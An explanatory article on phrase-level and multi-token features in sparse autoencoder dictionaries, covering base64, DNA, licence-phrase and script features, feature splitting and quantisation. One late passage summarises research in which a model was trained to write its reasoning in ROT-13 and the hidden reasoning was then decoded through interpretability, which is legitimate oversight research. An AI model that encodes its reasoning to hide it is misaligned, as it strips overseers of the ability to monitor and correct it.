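# Multi-token and phrase-level features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries of language models

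## How a sparse autoencoder reads text one token at a time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret, called features. One feature may fire on Arabic script, and another on the word "the" in mathematical prose. The features an SAE has learned make up its dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a one-layer language model, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the small open models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

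An SAE processes text one token at a time, but much of what a language model has to recognise spans several tokens, such as names, set phrases and encoded strings. How these appear in the SAE's dictionary and how they are affected by shrinking the dictionary or storing it at lower numerical precision depend on how the SAE works and how the language model has already processed the text.

### Tokens, activation vectors and superposition

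A language model reads text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a few characters or bytes. Many common English words are single tokens, while rarer text is split into several. The Arabic letter ث, for example, becomes two tokens in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, each standing for one byte. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers can train an SAE on the residual stream (the running sum to which every layer adds its output), on the output of an attention layer, or on the MLP, the block of neurons that processes each position separately.

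Single neurons are often hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in the one-layer model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A widely held explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too, an effect called interference.

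Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the trade-off in a tiny network with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere. Any particular phrase is absent from nearly every position in a text, so by this reasoning a network should be able to store many phrases with little interference.

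Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example that can be checked by hand. Three feature directions of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the dot products of the activation vector with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero then gives the correct strength for every feature. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

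Evidence from trained models is more limited, because nobody knows a trained network's true features in advance. Shi and colleagues review one experiment on phrases, by Gurnee and colleagues in 2023. In the early layers of Pythia models, individual neurons distinguished a compound word from other two-token sequences that shared one of its tokens, but also responded to unrelated sequences. For one compound word, the summed activations of three neurons identified it almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition, though they did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons.

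### The encoder, the reconstruction and the loss

The purpose of an SAE is to undo this packing. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations, and its decoder adds the active features back up into an approximation of x. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here W_e is a matrix with one row per feature, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of W_e works as a template. The better x matches it, the higher the score, and the feature's entry in b_e sets how good the match has to be before the feature fires at all. The decoder computes

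x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where the sum runs over all features and d_i is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one. A feature therefore has two halves, a rule for when it fires and a direction it adds. Bricken and colleagues let training set these separately. They found that features with similar directions ended up with templates tilted further apart, which reduces false firing between close relatives.

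Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The squared term measures reconstruction error, the distance between the activation vector and its rebuilt version. The other term is a sparsity penalty equal to the sum of the feature activations multiplied by λ, a constant the researcher chooses. It pushes most activations to zero. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of features active per token. For a dictionary of a given size, a lower L0 generally means a worse reconstruction.

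Because the penalty grows with the size of each activation, it also makes active features too weak. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest feature activations at each position and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues scaled it to a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), gives every feature its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active features directly. A variant of TopK common in recent work, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), selects the largest activations across a whole batch of activation vectors, so one token may use more features than another.

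Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. However, the pressure for sparsity can favour a composite feature, which combines several simpler features that often occur together.

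### How a phrase reaches a single position

These formulas don't refer to neighbouring tokens. The vector x belongs to one position, and the loss adds up one term per position. Shuffling the training data also removes the order of the text. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages, took the vectors of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them so that every batch of 8,192 came from many different passages. Most newer designs still work on single tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines six of them, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and finds that they all encode and rebuild individual token states.

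Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, restate the point in terms of probability. Minimising a loss is equivalent to maximising a probability whose logarithm is minus that loss. When the loss is a sum over positions, the probability is a product over positions, as it is for independent events. The standard objective therefore treats the features at one token as independent of the features at the next. But in the two models they measured, a context of 500 preceding tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation vector. This is evidence against the independence assumption, and it also suggests that the vector at a single position contains a lot of information about the context.

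A token's vector can hold information about earlier tokens because attention heads copy it there from the earlier tokens' vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that a model without attention layers has access only to the current token, so it can at best learn which token tends to follow which. An SAE trained on such a model's vectors could not contain phrase features. *Some intuitions about transformers* (Arora, 2022) describes the simplest kind of copying, done by head 4.11 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which moves information about each token to the token after it. Heads in the next layer can then detect a two-token sequence from a single position.

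If each word in the invented contract term "grey lantern clause" is one token, then by the middle of the model the vector at "clause" may hold the token itself and traces of "lantern" and "grey". The trace of "grey" can come directly from an attention head that reaches two tokens back. Alternatively, an earlier head can copy it to "lantern", and a later head can copy it from there to "clause".

One row of W_e could give 2 points for each of these three ingredients, with an offset of −5. The full phrase then scores 1, and the feature fires. "Paper lantern clause" scores −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The SAE has detected a three-token phrase by matching a template against one vector.

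### Three forms a phrase can take

The feature just described fires only on the last token of the phrase. Somebody who looks only at that token will see "clause" and may take it for a feature of that word. Gao and colleagues cite a real example from earlier work by Bills and colleagues, in which a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every instance of "stop" still scored high, because the scoring gave more weight to catching the feature's firings than to avoiding false alarms.

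A phrase can also appear as a chain, with a different feature on each token. One feature fires on "grey" in a contract, another on "lantern" after "grey", and a third on "clause" after "lantern". Each feature may raise the probability of the token on which the next one fires. Alternatively, a single feature may be active throughout the phrase. Such a feature usually responds to the kind of text and would also fire on the neighbouring sentences. The table lists these possibilities.

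| Feature | grey | lantern | clause | Condition for firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token feature | off | off | on | "clause" directly after "grey lantern" |
| Chain, at "grey" | on | off | off | "grey" in a contract |
| Chain, at "lantern" | off | on | off | "lantern" directly after "grey" |
| Chain, at "clause" | off | off | on | "clause" directly after "lantern" |
| Feature active throughout | on | on | on | any contract text |

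Strictly speaking, a phrase feature is one whose firing depends on a particular sequence of two or more tokens. The feature at "grey" does not meet this definition and the feature for contract text is a context feature, but the features in the other three rows qualify. The feature at "grey" fails because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector there holds no information about "lantern" beyond what the preceding text suggests. For the same reason, a feature that is active on every token of a phrase can seldom be specific to that phrase.

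These forms mix in practice, as in the Arabic features found by Bricken and colleagues. Their main Arabic feature behaves as a context feature. It was active on every token of one short Arabic passage, and 81% of the tokens it fired on were Arabic script, compared with 0.13% of the training text. But when the tokeniser splits a character into two tokens, this feature typically fires only on the second. A different feature fires on the first, so the two form a short chain within a single letter.

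### Quantisation and the four things to compress

Large dictionaries need a lot of memory. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, on a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. At 32 bits each, these would take up 80 gigabytes.

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits by rounding them to a coarse grid. An 8-bit grid has 256 values and a 4-bit grid only 16, so each bit removed makes the rounding coarser.

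Rounding is one way to compress, and it can apply to more than one part of the system. Four things may change, and a result for one of them does not carry over to the rest:

- The number of features. A dictionary with fewer entries has to cover the same text with broader ones, and some narrow features never form.
- The activation values f_i(x). A researcher can round them, or keep fewer of them per token, while leaving the templates and directions as they were.
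- The precision of the SAE's own numbers, meaning its templates, offsets and directions, either during training or afterwards. At the interpretability company Goodfire, chanind-goodfire, in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, fitted a dictionary of 1,048,576 features on a single GPU this way. The savings had to leave out the optimiser state, the running record that the training algorithm keeps for each weight.
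- The model being read. Here the SAE is a frozen dictionary, one that stays unchanged while the language model's weights lose precision, so that the vector x shifts under a fixed template. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) covers tests of this kind on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, from 8 bits down to 4.

Few compression studies report results for phrase features separately. An average over a whole dictionary is weak evidence about them, since losing a feature that fires on one token in a million would barely change the average reconstruction error. The invented contract term suggests how compression could damage a phrase feature. The full phrase cleared the feature's threshold by a single point, and "paper lantern clause" missed it by the same margin. If rounding in the template, the offset or the vector x lowered the score by more than a point, the feature would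 no longer fire on its own phrase, and if rounding raised the score by that much, the feature would wrongly fire on "paper lantern clause". Only measurement can determine how close real phrase features are to their thresholds.

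## Base64 strings in a one-layer model

Base64 encodes computer data as letters, digits and two symbols. The resulting strings look random and usually run over many tokens. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found features for such strings in a small language model and followed them through dictionaries of increasing size. Their work was one of the first detailed studies of how an SAE represents a kind of text that spans many tokens.

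Base64 strings have no fixed wording, so the features that respond to them are context features, not phrase features in the strict sense. They are still a good place to start because base64 follows exact rules, which let researchers calculate how likely a piece of text is to be base64 and compare that likelihood with a feature's activity.

### The model and its dictionaries

The language model was a transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They then trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP.

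They chose such a small model partly because it took little compute to train for a long time. It also does very little computation between the MLP and the output, so they could calculate almost directly how a feature changes the model's predictions. This is much harder in a model with dozens of layers.

The label A/1/2357 refers to feature 2357 in dictionary 1 of model A. Dictionary A/0 has 512 features, A/1 has 4,096 and A/2 has 16,384. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model, B, on the same data with a different random seed to check whether the same features formed again.

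### Decoding a base64 string by hand

Base64 encodes data as text so that it can pass through channels that accept only text, such as email. The encoder splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one character. Six bits have 64 possible values, each with its own character: A to Z stand for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 for 52 to 61, + for 62 and / for 63. The encoded data is about 33% longer than the original (BlazingCDN, *What Is Base64 Encoding?*).

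The string ICAgICAg, which later helped to explain one of the features, is the group ICAg written twice. Decoding the group starts with converting each character back to its number and writing that number as six bits.

| Character | Number | Six bits |
|---|---|---|
| I | 8 | 001000 |
| C | 2 | 000010 |
| A | 0 | 000000 |
| g | 32 | 100000 |

Together the bits are 001000000010000000100000, which is the byte 00100000 three times. That byte is the number 32, which stands for a space in ASCII, the standard set of codes for English letters, digits and punctuation. ICAg therefore decodes to three spaces and ICAgICAg to six. Runs of spaces are common in code because programmers use them to indent lines.

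### A score for how likely text is to be base64

To test feature A/1/2357, Bricken and colleagues needed a separate measure of which tokens belong to base64 strings. They used a likelihood ratio as a proxy. For a piece of text s, it compares the probability of s as random base64 with its probability in the training data as a whole:

score(s) = log( P(s | base64) / P(s) )

P(s | base64) is a product with a factor of 1/64 for each base64 character in s and 10⁻¹⁰ for each other character. P(s) is the product of the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A positive score means that s is more probable as base64 than as ordinary text.

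Suppose the token "zf" makes up one in a million tokens of the training data and "the" makes up 1%. In random base64, the probability of "zf" is 1/64 × 1/64, or 1 in 4,096, which is 244 times its frequency in the training data. The natural logarithm of 244 is 5.5, so "zf" gets a score of 5.5. The probability of "the" in random base64 is only 1 in 262,144, which gives it a score of about −7.9. The score is negative because "the" is much more common in the training data than in random base64, even though all three of its letters are valid base64 characters.

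The scores of neighbouring tokens add up, since the logarithm of a product is a sum. Three tokens like "zf" in a row would score 16.5, which is much stronger evidence than a single such token. Bricken and colleagues expected a feature's activation to depend partly on preceding tokens, so at each position they scored stretches of text of different lengths ending at the current token and kept the highest score.

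The correlation between this score and the activity of A/1/2357 was just 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Randomly chosen examples from each level of activation nevertheless showed that the feature was quite specific to base64, and Bricken and colleagues attributed the low correlation mostly to the proxy being too broad.

Their main example is hexadecimal, a notation for numbers that uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, all of which are also base64 characters. If the hexadecimal token "3F" were as rare as "zf", it would get the same score of 5.5. The proxy compares base64 only with text in general, so it gives a high score to any unusual string made of base64 characters. In the dictionary of 4,096 features, hexadecimal strings have their own feature, A/1/3817.

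This explanation is plausible, though recomputing the correlation without hexadecimal strings would have tested it more directly. The feature also stays off on single digits inside base64 strings, where the proxy can still give a high score, and this should lower the correlation too.

The feature for DNA sequences, A/1/2937, matched its proxy much better, with a correlation of 0.8. For this proxy, the researchers modelled a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with a probability of 1/4. They always scored at least two tokens together, because a single token such as "CAT" also occurs in other text. They also reduced the score to a yes or no, so the two correlations may not be strictly comparable.

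When the DNA feature and its proxy disagreed, the feature was usually right. For example, the space in "TGG AGT" makes the proxy fail, but the feature still fires. The feature also fires on the last two characters of "5'-", a prefix that is not DNA but introduces a DNA sequence. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the DNA that follows.

The match is probably closer for DNA because no other feature in the dictionary of 4,096 is devoted to it, while several features represent base64. Another likely reason is that many kinds of identifier look like base64, but little other text looks like a long string of A, T, C and G. The DNA feature sometimes stays off for the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only feature active. This delay is expected of a feature that needs evidence from several tokens.

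Bricken and colleagues acknowledge picking these features because they were easy to analyse. Few features can be defined by a short formula, and no simple proxy exists for text about fantasy games, for example. The base64 and DNA results show that an SAE can find clear context features, but not how common such features are.

### A second model and the best single neuron

To check whether A/1/2357 was an accident of one training run, Bricken and colleagues took a dictionary of the same size for model B and found the feature whose activity best matched it on about 41 million tokens. That feature, B/1/2165, had a correlation of 0.85 with A/1/2357 and also fired specifically on base64. The DNA feature's best match had a correlation of 0.92, and the median for the whole dictionary was 0.72.

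No single neuron closely matches the base64 feature, and the best match has a correlation of only 0.18 with it. That neuron responds to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of URLs, and it mainly promotes other tokens, such as filename endings.

This is typical of SAE features in small models. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that 4% of the features could each be explained well by one neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The other 92% were spread more widely. Some models do have base64 neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported one in *Softmax Linear Units*, in a model with an activation function they had designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues were pleased to find base64 again because it suggested that models with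 different designs and training data learn to recognise it.

### What the feature does to the model's output

This evidence concerns when the feature fires. A feature could fire in the right places and still have no effect on the model, because the SAE might have learned a pattern in the training text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues therefore also examined how the feature affects the model's prediction of the next token.

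A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, each unit of a feature's activation adds a roughly fixed amount to each logit. The researchers estimated these amounts, which they call logit weights, by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrices between the MLP and the output and approximating one rescaling step. The SAE is trained without these matrices, so the logit weights are independent evidence about the feature.

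Most tokens had weights close to zero, which the researchers attribute mainly to interference between features. A separate group of tokens, highly specific to base64, had much higher weights. The two groups were less sharply separated than for Arabic script, because tokens made of ordinary letters can appear in both base64 and ordinary text. For example, "fr" is a plausible piece of base64 but also a common abbreviation for French. The model already gives "fr" some probability in ordinary text, so it needs to raise that probability less in base64.

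The researchers also changed the feature directly. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting base64, and holding it at a high value made the model write base64 text. When they held their Arabic feature at a high value and prompted the model with the numbers 1 to 10 separated by commas, it continued the list in Arabic script. These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations because they show that the features change what the model writes.

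As a further control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which erased everything it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model using the same text. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as code, and the researchers could not interpret them sensibly. Patterns in the text alone therefore cannot fully explain the trained model's features.

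### One feature becomes three

In the smallest dictionary, A/0, only one feature, A/0/45, is specific to base64, and it seems to fire on every token of every base64 string. In A/1, which is eight times larger, three features divide up the same tokens. A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters, A/1/2364 on single digits, and A/1/1544 on some strings but not others, with no obvious rule. A/2 has many more. This is feature splitting, and the extra features at first looked like a fault in the method.

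The model has a separate digit feature because of the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The tokeniser joins some neighbouring characters, including pairs of digits, into longer tokens. The string Bq89mp, for example, becomes "Bq", "89" and "mp", never "Bq", "8", "9" and "mp". If a digit stands alone as a token, the next character can't be another digit, so the current token helps predict the next one even in a completely random string.

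The logit weights of the two features fit this explanation. Both features promote largely the same tokens, but the digit feature gives much lower weights to digits. Joshua Batson, a co-author of the study who posts as thebasepoint (2023), found that the two features' weights agree closely, with ten exceptions.

In random base64, the next character has 64 equally likely values, or 6 bits of uncertainty. Ruling out the ten digits leaves 54 values, or about 5.75 bits, so the model can reduce its loss by up to a quarter of a bit each time a digit stands alone. This gain is small, but it can still affect what the model learns if it occurs often enough.

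A/1/1544 was harder to explain. According to thebasepoint, another co-author, Brian Chen, noticed that it fired strongly on "ICAg", which is base64 for three spaces. He then decoded the examples that activated the feature, and every one decoded cleanly into readable text, usually code. Bricken and colleagues report the same clue with the token "ICAgICAg". They found no readable text in the top examples for the letter and digit features.

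The model can make this distinction without decoding the string, because encoded text follows a pattern. Every ASCII code is below 128, so the first bit of each byte is always 0. The first character in each group of four must therefore have a value below 32, which limits it to the capital letters and a to f. In random data, half of all groups would meet this condition, and the chance of ten in a row doing so is about 1 in 1,000. If the encoded text starts with a lower-case letter, the first character can only be Y, Z or a to e.

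This pattern might be difficult for a one-layer model to use directly, because tokens do not line up with groups of four characters. Frequent tokens would be easier to use. "ICAgICAg" is a single token despite being eight characters long, which suggests that it was common in the text used to build the tokeniser. A feature that responded to a few dozen such tokens, both as the current token and earlier in the string, would look much like a detector of encoded text. The published examples do not show which of these cues A/1/1544 depends on. If it relied on the current token alone, it would be a single-token feature whose examples happened to come from long strings.

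The 512-feature dictionary still recognises base64 as a context, but unlike the 4,096-feature dictionary, it cannot separate digits from letters, or encoded text from other data, even though the underlying language model is the same and still makes these distinctions.

### Why features split

As a general explanation, Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of "true features" that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find, and that many of these features form clusters with very similar directions. A small dictionary doesn't have enough entries for every feature, so it learns one broad feature that covers a whole cluster less precisely.

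The researchers suggest that features cluster because they have similar effects on the output. The letter and digit features, for example, raise the probability of much the same tokens, apart from the ten digits, so it makes sense for the model to give them similar directions. When they plotted the feature directions from dictionaries A/0, A/1 and A/2 on one two-dimensional map, the base64 features from all three formed a cluster.

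Other features split in the same way. One feature in A/0 fires on "the" in mathematical writing and promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In A/2, a version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Features may also merge between one dictionary and the next, so a narrow feature in A/2 may be related to more than one broader feature in A/0.

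If the conjecture is right, researchers do not need to find exactly the right dictionary size. A small dictionary would summarize a large one, representing broad contexts accurately but details only roughly. This would help anyone who wants to compress a dictionary, at least for context features.

Splitting would occur even if no ideal set of features existed, because a larger dictionary always allows finer distinctions. Bricken and colleagues note that some information in the model may vary continuously, in which case no finite list of features would be correct and splitting could continue indefinitely. They also accept that the sparsity penalty may cause some of the splitting. Their results don't show splitting coming to an end, since larger dictionaries kept yielding more features and rarer ones, even after the researchers excluded those that almost never fired.

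### A feature that makes itself fire again

The base64 feature promotes tokens typical of base64, such as "Qg" and "zA". When the model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its input. If it produces "Qg", the base64 feature fires on that token and promotes more base64, which makes the feature likely to fire again. Bricken and colleagues compare this to a finite state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. The base64 feature in A/0 is the simplest case, with a single state that leads back to itself.

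The feature at one position is linked to the same feature at the next position only through the text, not by any connection inside the model. The model learned to predict base64 after base64 because its training data followed that pattern, and the loop appears only when the model's output is fed back as input.

Such a loop can produce long strings. If the model had a 95% chance of continuing the string after each token, a string would last 20 tokens on average. No feature would have to store the length of the string or any particular sequence within it. In a memorised phrase, by contrast, each token has to lead to one specific successor.

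Splitting turns the one-state loop of A/0 into a loop with two states. With the features of A/1, a single digit activates the digit feature, which makes another digit less likely. The next token is then likely to be made of letters and activate the letter feature, after which either kind of token can follow. A/1 describes the same model behaviour as A/0, but in more detail.

### Encoded text in larger models

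Researchers seem to have published little since then, including in 2025 and 2026, on SAE features for base64, ciphers or other encodings in large models. The most direct evidence comes from Neuronpedia, a website for looking up individual features, which lists several candidates in Gemma, Google's family of open models. Language models write most of the site's labels, so a label is a guess about what the feature responds to rather than a test result.

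One feature at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B has the label "Base64 encoded strings" and fires on about 0.001% of tokens. Its page shows no examples of text on which it fires, and the tokens it promotes most include the Italian word for June and a French word for "carried out". The label therefore has little visible support, but the strange promoted tokens don't prove it wrong, because a model this deep has many later layers that can change the feature's effect.

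Other labels have a problem similar to that of the 2023 proxy. Neuronpedia labels a feature at layer 31 of the same model "base64 and hex strings", which combines two contexts that had separate features in the one-layer model. It gives a feature in Gemma 3 12B two labels, "base64 encoding" and one that describes long identifiers that mix letters and digits, such as hashes and transaction IDs. Only a test on strings of each kind could show which label is more accurate.

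Labels can also fail to distinguish encoded text from text about encoding. According to Neuronpedia, one Gemma 2 27B feature labelled "base64 encoding" promotes "Sixty", "6", "encoder" and "encoded", which fit the name "base64" better than an encoded string. The evidence for hexadecimal is more consistent. All three labels that Neuronpedia shows for a feature at layer 10 of the same model mention hexadecimal, and the examples include commit hashes (the codes that identify versions of a program).

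Work on ciphers has used other methods. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They then applied the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activation vector as if it came from the last layer to find the token the model would predict.

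In the middle and later layers, the most likely token was often the English translation of the word the model was writing in cipher. The effect was strongest around layer 58. Fang and Marks used this to reconstruct much of the hidden reasoning without giving their method the cipher's key. They caution that their light training may have left the original model's English representations in place, and that a code that emerged on its own might be harder to read.

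Their experiment did not use an SAE, so it can't show whether a dictionary would contain a feature for ROT-13 text or for particular words in cipher. But it shows that a large model can represent the meaning of a whole encoded word at one position before the word is complete. An SAE trained at that layer might therefore use the same feature for an encoded word and its English translation, and a search for features specific to the cipher could miss that feature.

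## Memorised phrases and fixed sequences

Unlike a base64 string, a memorised phrase has only one correct continuation at each step. Bricken and colleagues found an example, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", in their one-layer model. This standard legal wording appears in many source files because popular open-source licences include it in their file headers, so it probably occurred many times in the training data.

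### A chain of features for a licence phrase

A sequence of features covers part of the phrase, and no single feature represents all of it. Each feature fires at one step and raises the probability of the next token, and the next feature fires on that token. As with the base64 loop, the features are linked only through the text.

The table shows a simplified version of such a chain, in which every word is a single token.

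| Current token | Condition for firing | Token promoted |
|---|---|---|
| FITNESS | "FITNESS" after "MERCHANTABILITY or" | FOR |
| FOR | "FOR" after "FITNESS" | A |
| A | "A" after "FITNESS FOR" | PARTICULAR |
| PARTICULAR | "PARTICULAR" after "FOR A" | PURPOSE |

The current token "A" is not enough to predict "PARTICULAR", because a capital "A" can come before almost any noun. Only the earlier words make "PARTICULAR" likely, and a feature that depends on those words is a phrase feature in the strict sense.

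A chain also needs to be more accurate than a loop. The phrase has six steps from first word to last. If the model gave the right word a 95% chance at each step, it would complete the phrase about 74% of the time, and at 99%, about 94% of the time. In a base64 string, an unexpected letter usually does no harm, because the result is still base64.

Bricken and colleagues describe the features in the chain as nearly binary, responding to one very specific situation. They connect this to work by Henighan and colleagues, in which a toy network trained repeatedly on a small dataset stored individual examples instead of general features. They were somewhat surprised to find such narrow features in a layer of 512 neurons. Superposition makes such features possible, but they expect the mechanism to be very noisy because these features share their neurons with many others.

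### Why the chain needs a large dictionary

The chain appears only in relatively large dictionaries, such as A/4, which is larger than A/2 and includes a feature numbered 22,414.

The likely reason is that a rare phrase contributes little to the SAE's average loss. If "FITNESS" in this phrase made up one in a million tokens, the 8 billion training vectors would include about 8,000 examples of it. That is plenty to learn from, but a small dictionary reduces the loss more by using an entry for something common.

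The 512 features of A/0 therefore represent capital letters more generally. A/0/207 fires on the capitalised parts of variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, and A/0/358 fires on the underscores between them. Each promotes tokens that activate the other. Together they represent the pattern for writing such names without storing any particular name.

The model may still hold what A/0 leaves out, as with the kinds of base64, so anyone looking for memorised text with a small dictionary could miss some.

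### COVID-19 and a journal abbreviation

Some fixed sequences need only one feature. For example, A/2/12310 predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Bricken and colleagues call it a trigram feature because it involves two tokens that the model has already read and a third that the model predicts. If "COVID" and the hyphen are single tokens, the feature has to fire on a hyphen that follows "COVID".

The model uses the MLP as well as attention to do this, although an attention head at the hyphen could in principle copy information from "COVID" and raise the logit of "19" directly. One possible reason comes from the researchers' discussion of why there are hundreds of features for "the" in different subjects. If a model represents a token and its context separately, their effects on the logits add up, but a feature for the combination allows a sharper prediction.

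The same reasoning may apply to "COVID-19". Suppose "COVID" added 3 to the logit of "19" wherever it occurred and a hyphen added 2. Hyphens in unrelated text would then also multiply the odds of "19" by about 7. A feature for "COVID" followed by a hyphen could add all 5 after that sequence and nothing elsewhere.

Another narrow feature, A/1/3949, fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and promotes the full stop that comes next. It also fires occasionally on "pgen" and "pcbi", the abbreviations for two related journals. The feature is active on one in 5,000 tokens (0.02%). Some of its weaker activations are less specific, so Bricken and colleagues conclude only that at least one in 10,000 tokens in the Pile is such an abbreviation. The rate is this high because the Pile contains so much scientific text.

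"Pone" is rare in other text, so this may be a single-token feature and not strictly a phrase feature. It is still useful here because its correct output is a single token, which creates a problem when researchers compare models.

The second model has a nearly identical feature, B/1/3321. The activations of the two features have a correlation of 0.98, and both features strongly promote the full stop. Their logit weights are negatively correlated only because their small, mostly accidental effects on other tokens differ.

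A rough calculation shows that one important token can have little effect on the correlation. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the weight of the full stop is ten standard deviations above the average in both models. If all the other weights were unrelated, the shared full stop would produce a correlation of only about 0.002. Chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.004 in either direction for a vocabulary of this size, so even a slight negative relationship among the other weights would make the overall correlation negative.

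These other weights have little effect on the model's predictions, because after "pone" the tokens concerned are already very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues therefore also compared features by what they call attribution. At each position, they multiplied the feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next:

attribution at position j = f(t_j) × v(t_{j+1})

Here f(t_j) is the feature's activation on the current token and v(t_{j+1}) is its logit weight for the next one. After "pone", the next token is nearly always a full stop, so the irrelevant weights rarely enter the attribution. Across the dictionary, features with similar activations tended to have similar attributions. For phrase features, comparing attributions is safer than comparing raw logit weights, since a phrase feature may have only one token to promote.

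### Characters that take two tokens

The shortest fixed sequences occur within a single character. The Tamil letter ண, for example, consists of the token `\xe0\xae` followed by the token `\xa3`. The first token narrows the choice to 64 positions in the Tamil block of Unicode, and the second selects one of them.

Bricken and colleagues found pairs of features like the Arabic one for several other scripts. In each pair, one feature fires on a character's opening token and promotes tokens that can complete the character, while the other fires on the completing token and promotes the opening token of another character. The byte `\xa3` occurs in characters from Tamil and other scripts, so a completing feature specific to Tamil has to depend on the preceding token or the surrounding text.

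Feature A/1/1016 fires on `\xd7`, the first token of most Hebrew letters. The main Hebrew feature, A/1/416, has a correlation of only 0.55 with a measure of whether text is in Hebrew script. This may be partly because the two features split Hebrew text between them. A researcher who looked only at the main feature would underestimate how well the dictionary covers Hebrew.

Chinese is more complicated because many common characters have their own token, while others take two. One feature fires on complete characters and on the second token of split ones, and another fires on the first token of split characters. This grouping makes sense for predicting the next token, because the same tokens can follow a complete character and the end of a split one.

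### Features of the model or of its training text

Repeated text makes it hard to tell whether a feature reflects something the model has learned. If a passage occurs many times with the same words before it, the model produces the same activation vectors each time, whatever its weights. An SAE with enough features could learn to reconstruct these vectors even if the model had learned nothing. This is plausible because *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that SAEs organise themselves around the most common n-grams in their input.

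The control with shuffled weights addresses part of this problem. The shuffled model still yielded features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature", but Bricken and colleagues could not interpret the rest.

When a language model wrote explanations of the features and used them to predict activations, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than A/1's because many of the shuffled model's features were single-token features, which are easy to explain. Among the remaining features, A/1's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored similarly to neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

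The results for output were clearer. The language model also judged which tokens each feature would promote, a test where random guessing scores 50%. The median score was 74% for A/1 and 50% for the shuffled model.

The control shows that frequent tokens are enough to produce single-token features, but it is inconclusive about the licence phrase because the comparison was with A/1 and the chain appears only in larger dictionaries. A dictionary as large as A/4 trained on the shuffled model might also contain features for the phrase, but there would be no reason for them to promote the correct next word. The best evidence that the chain comes from the model is therefore the match between where its features fire and what they promote. Switching off the feature at "A" and measuring how far the probability of "PARTICULAR" falls would test this directly.

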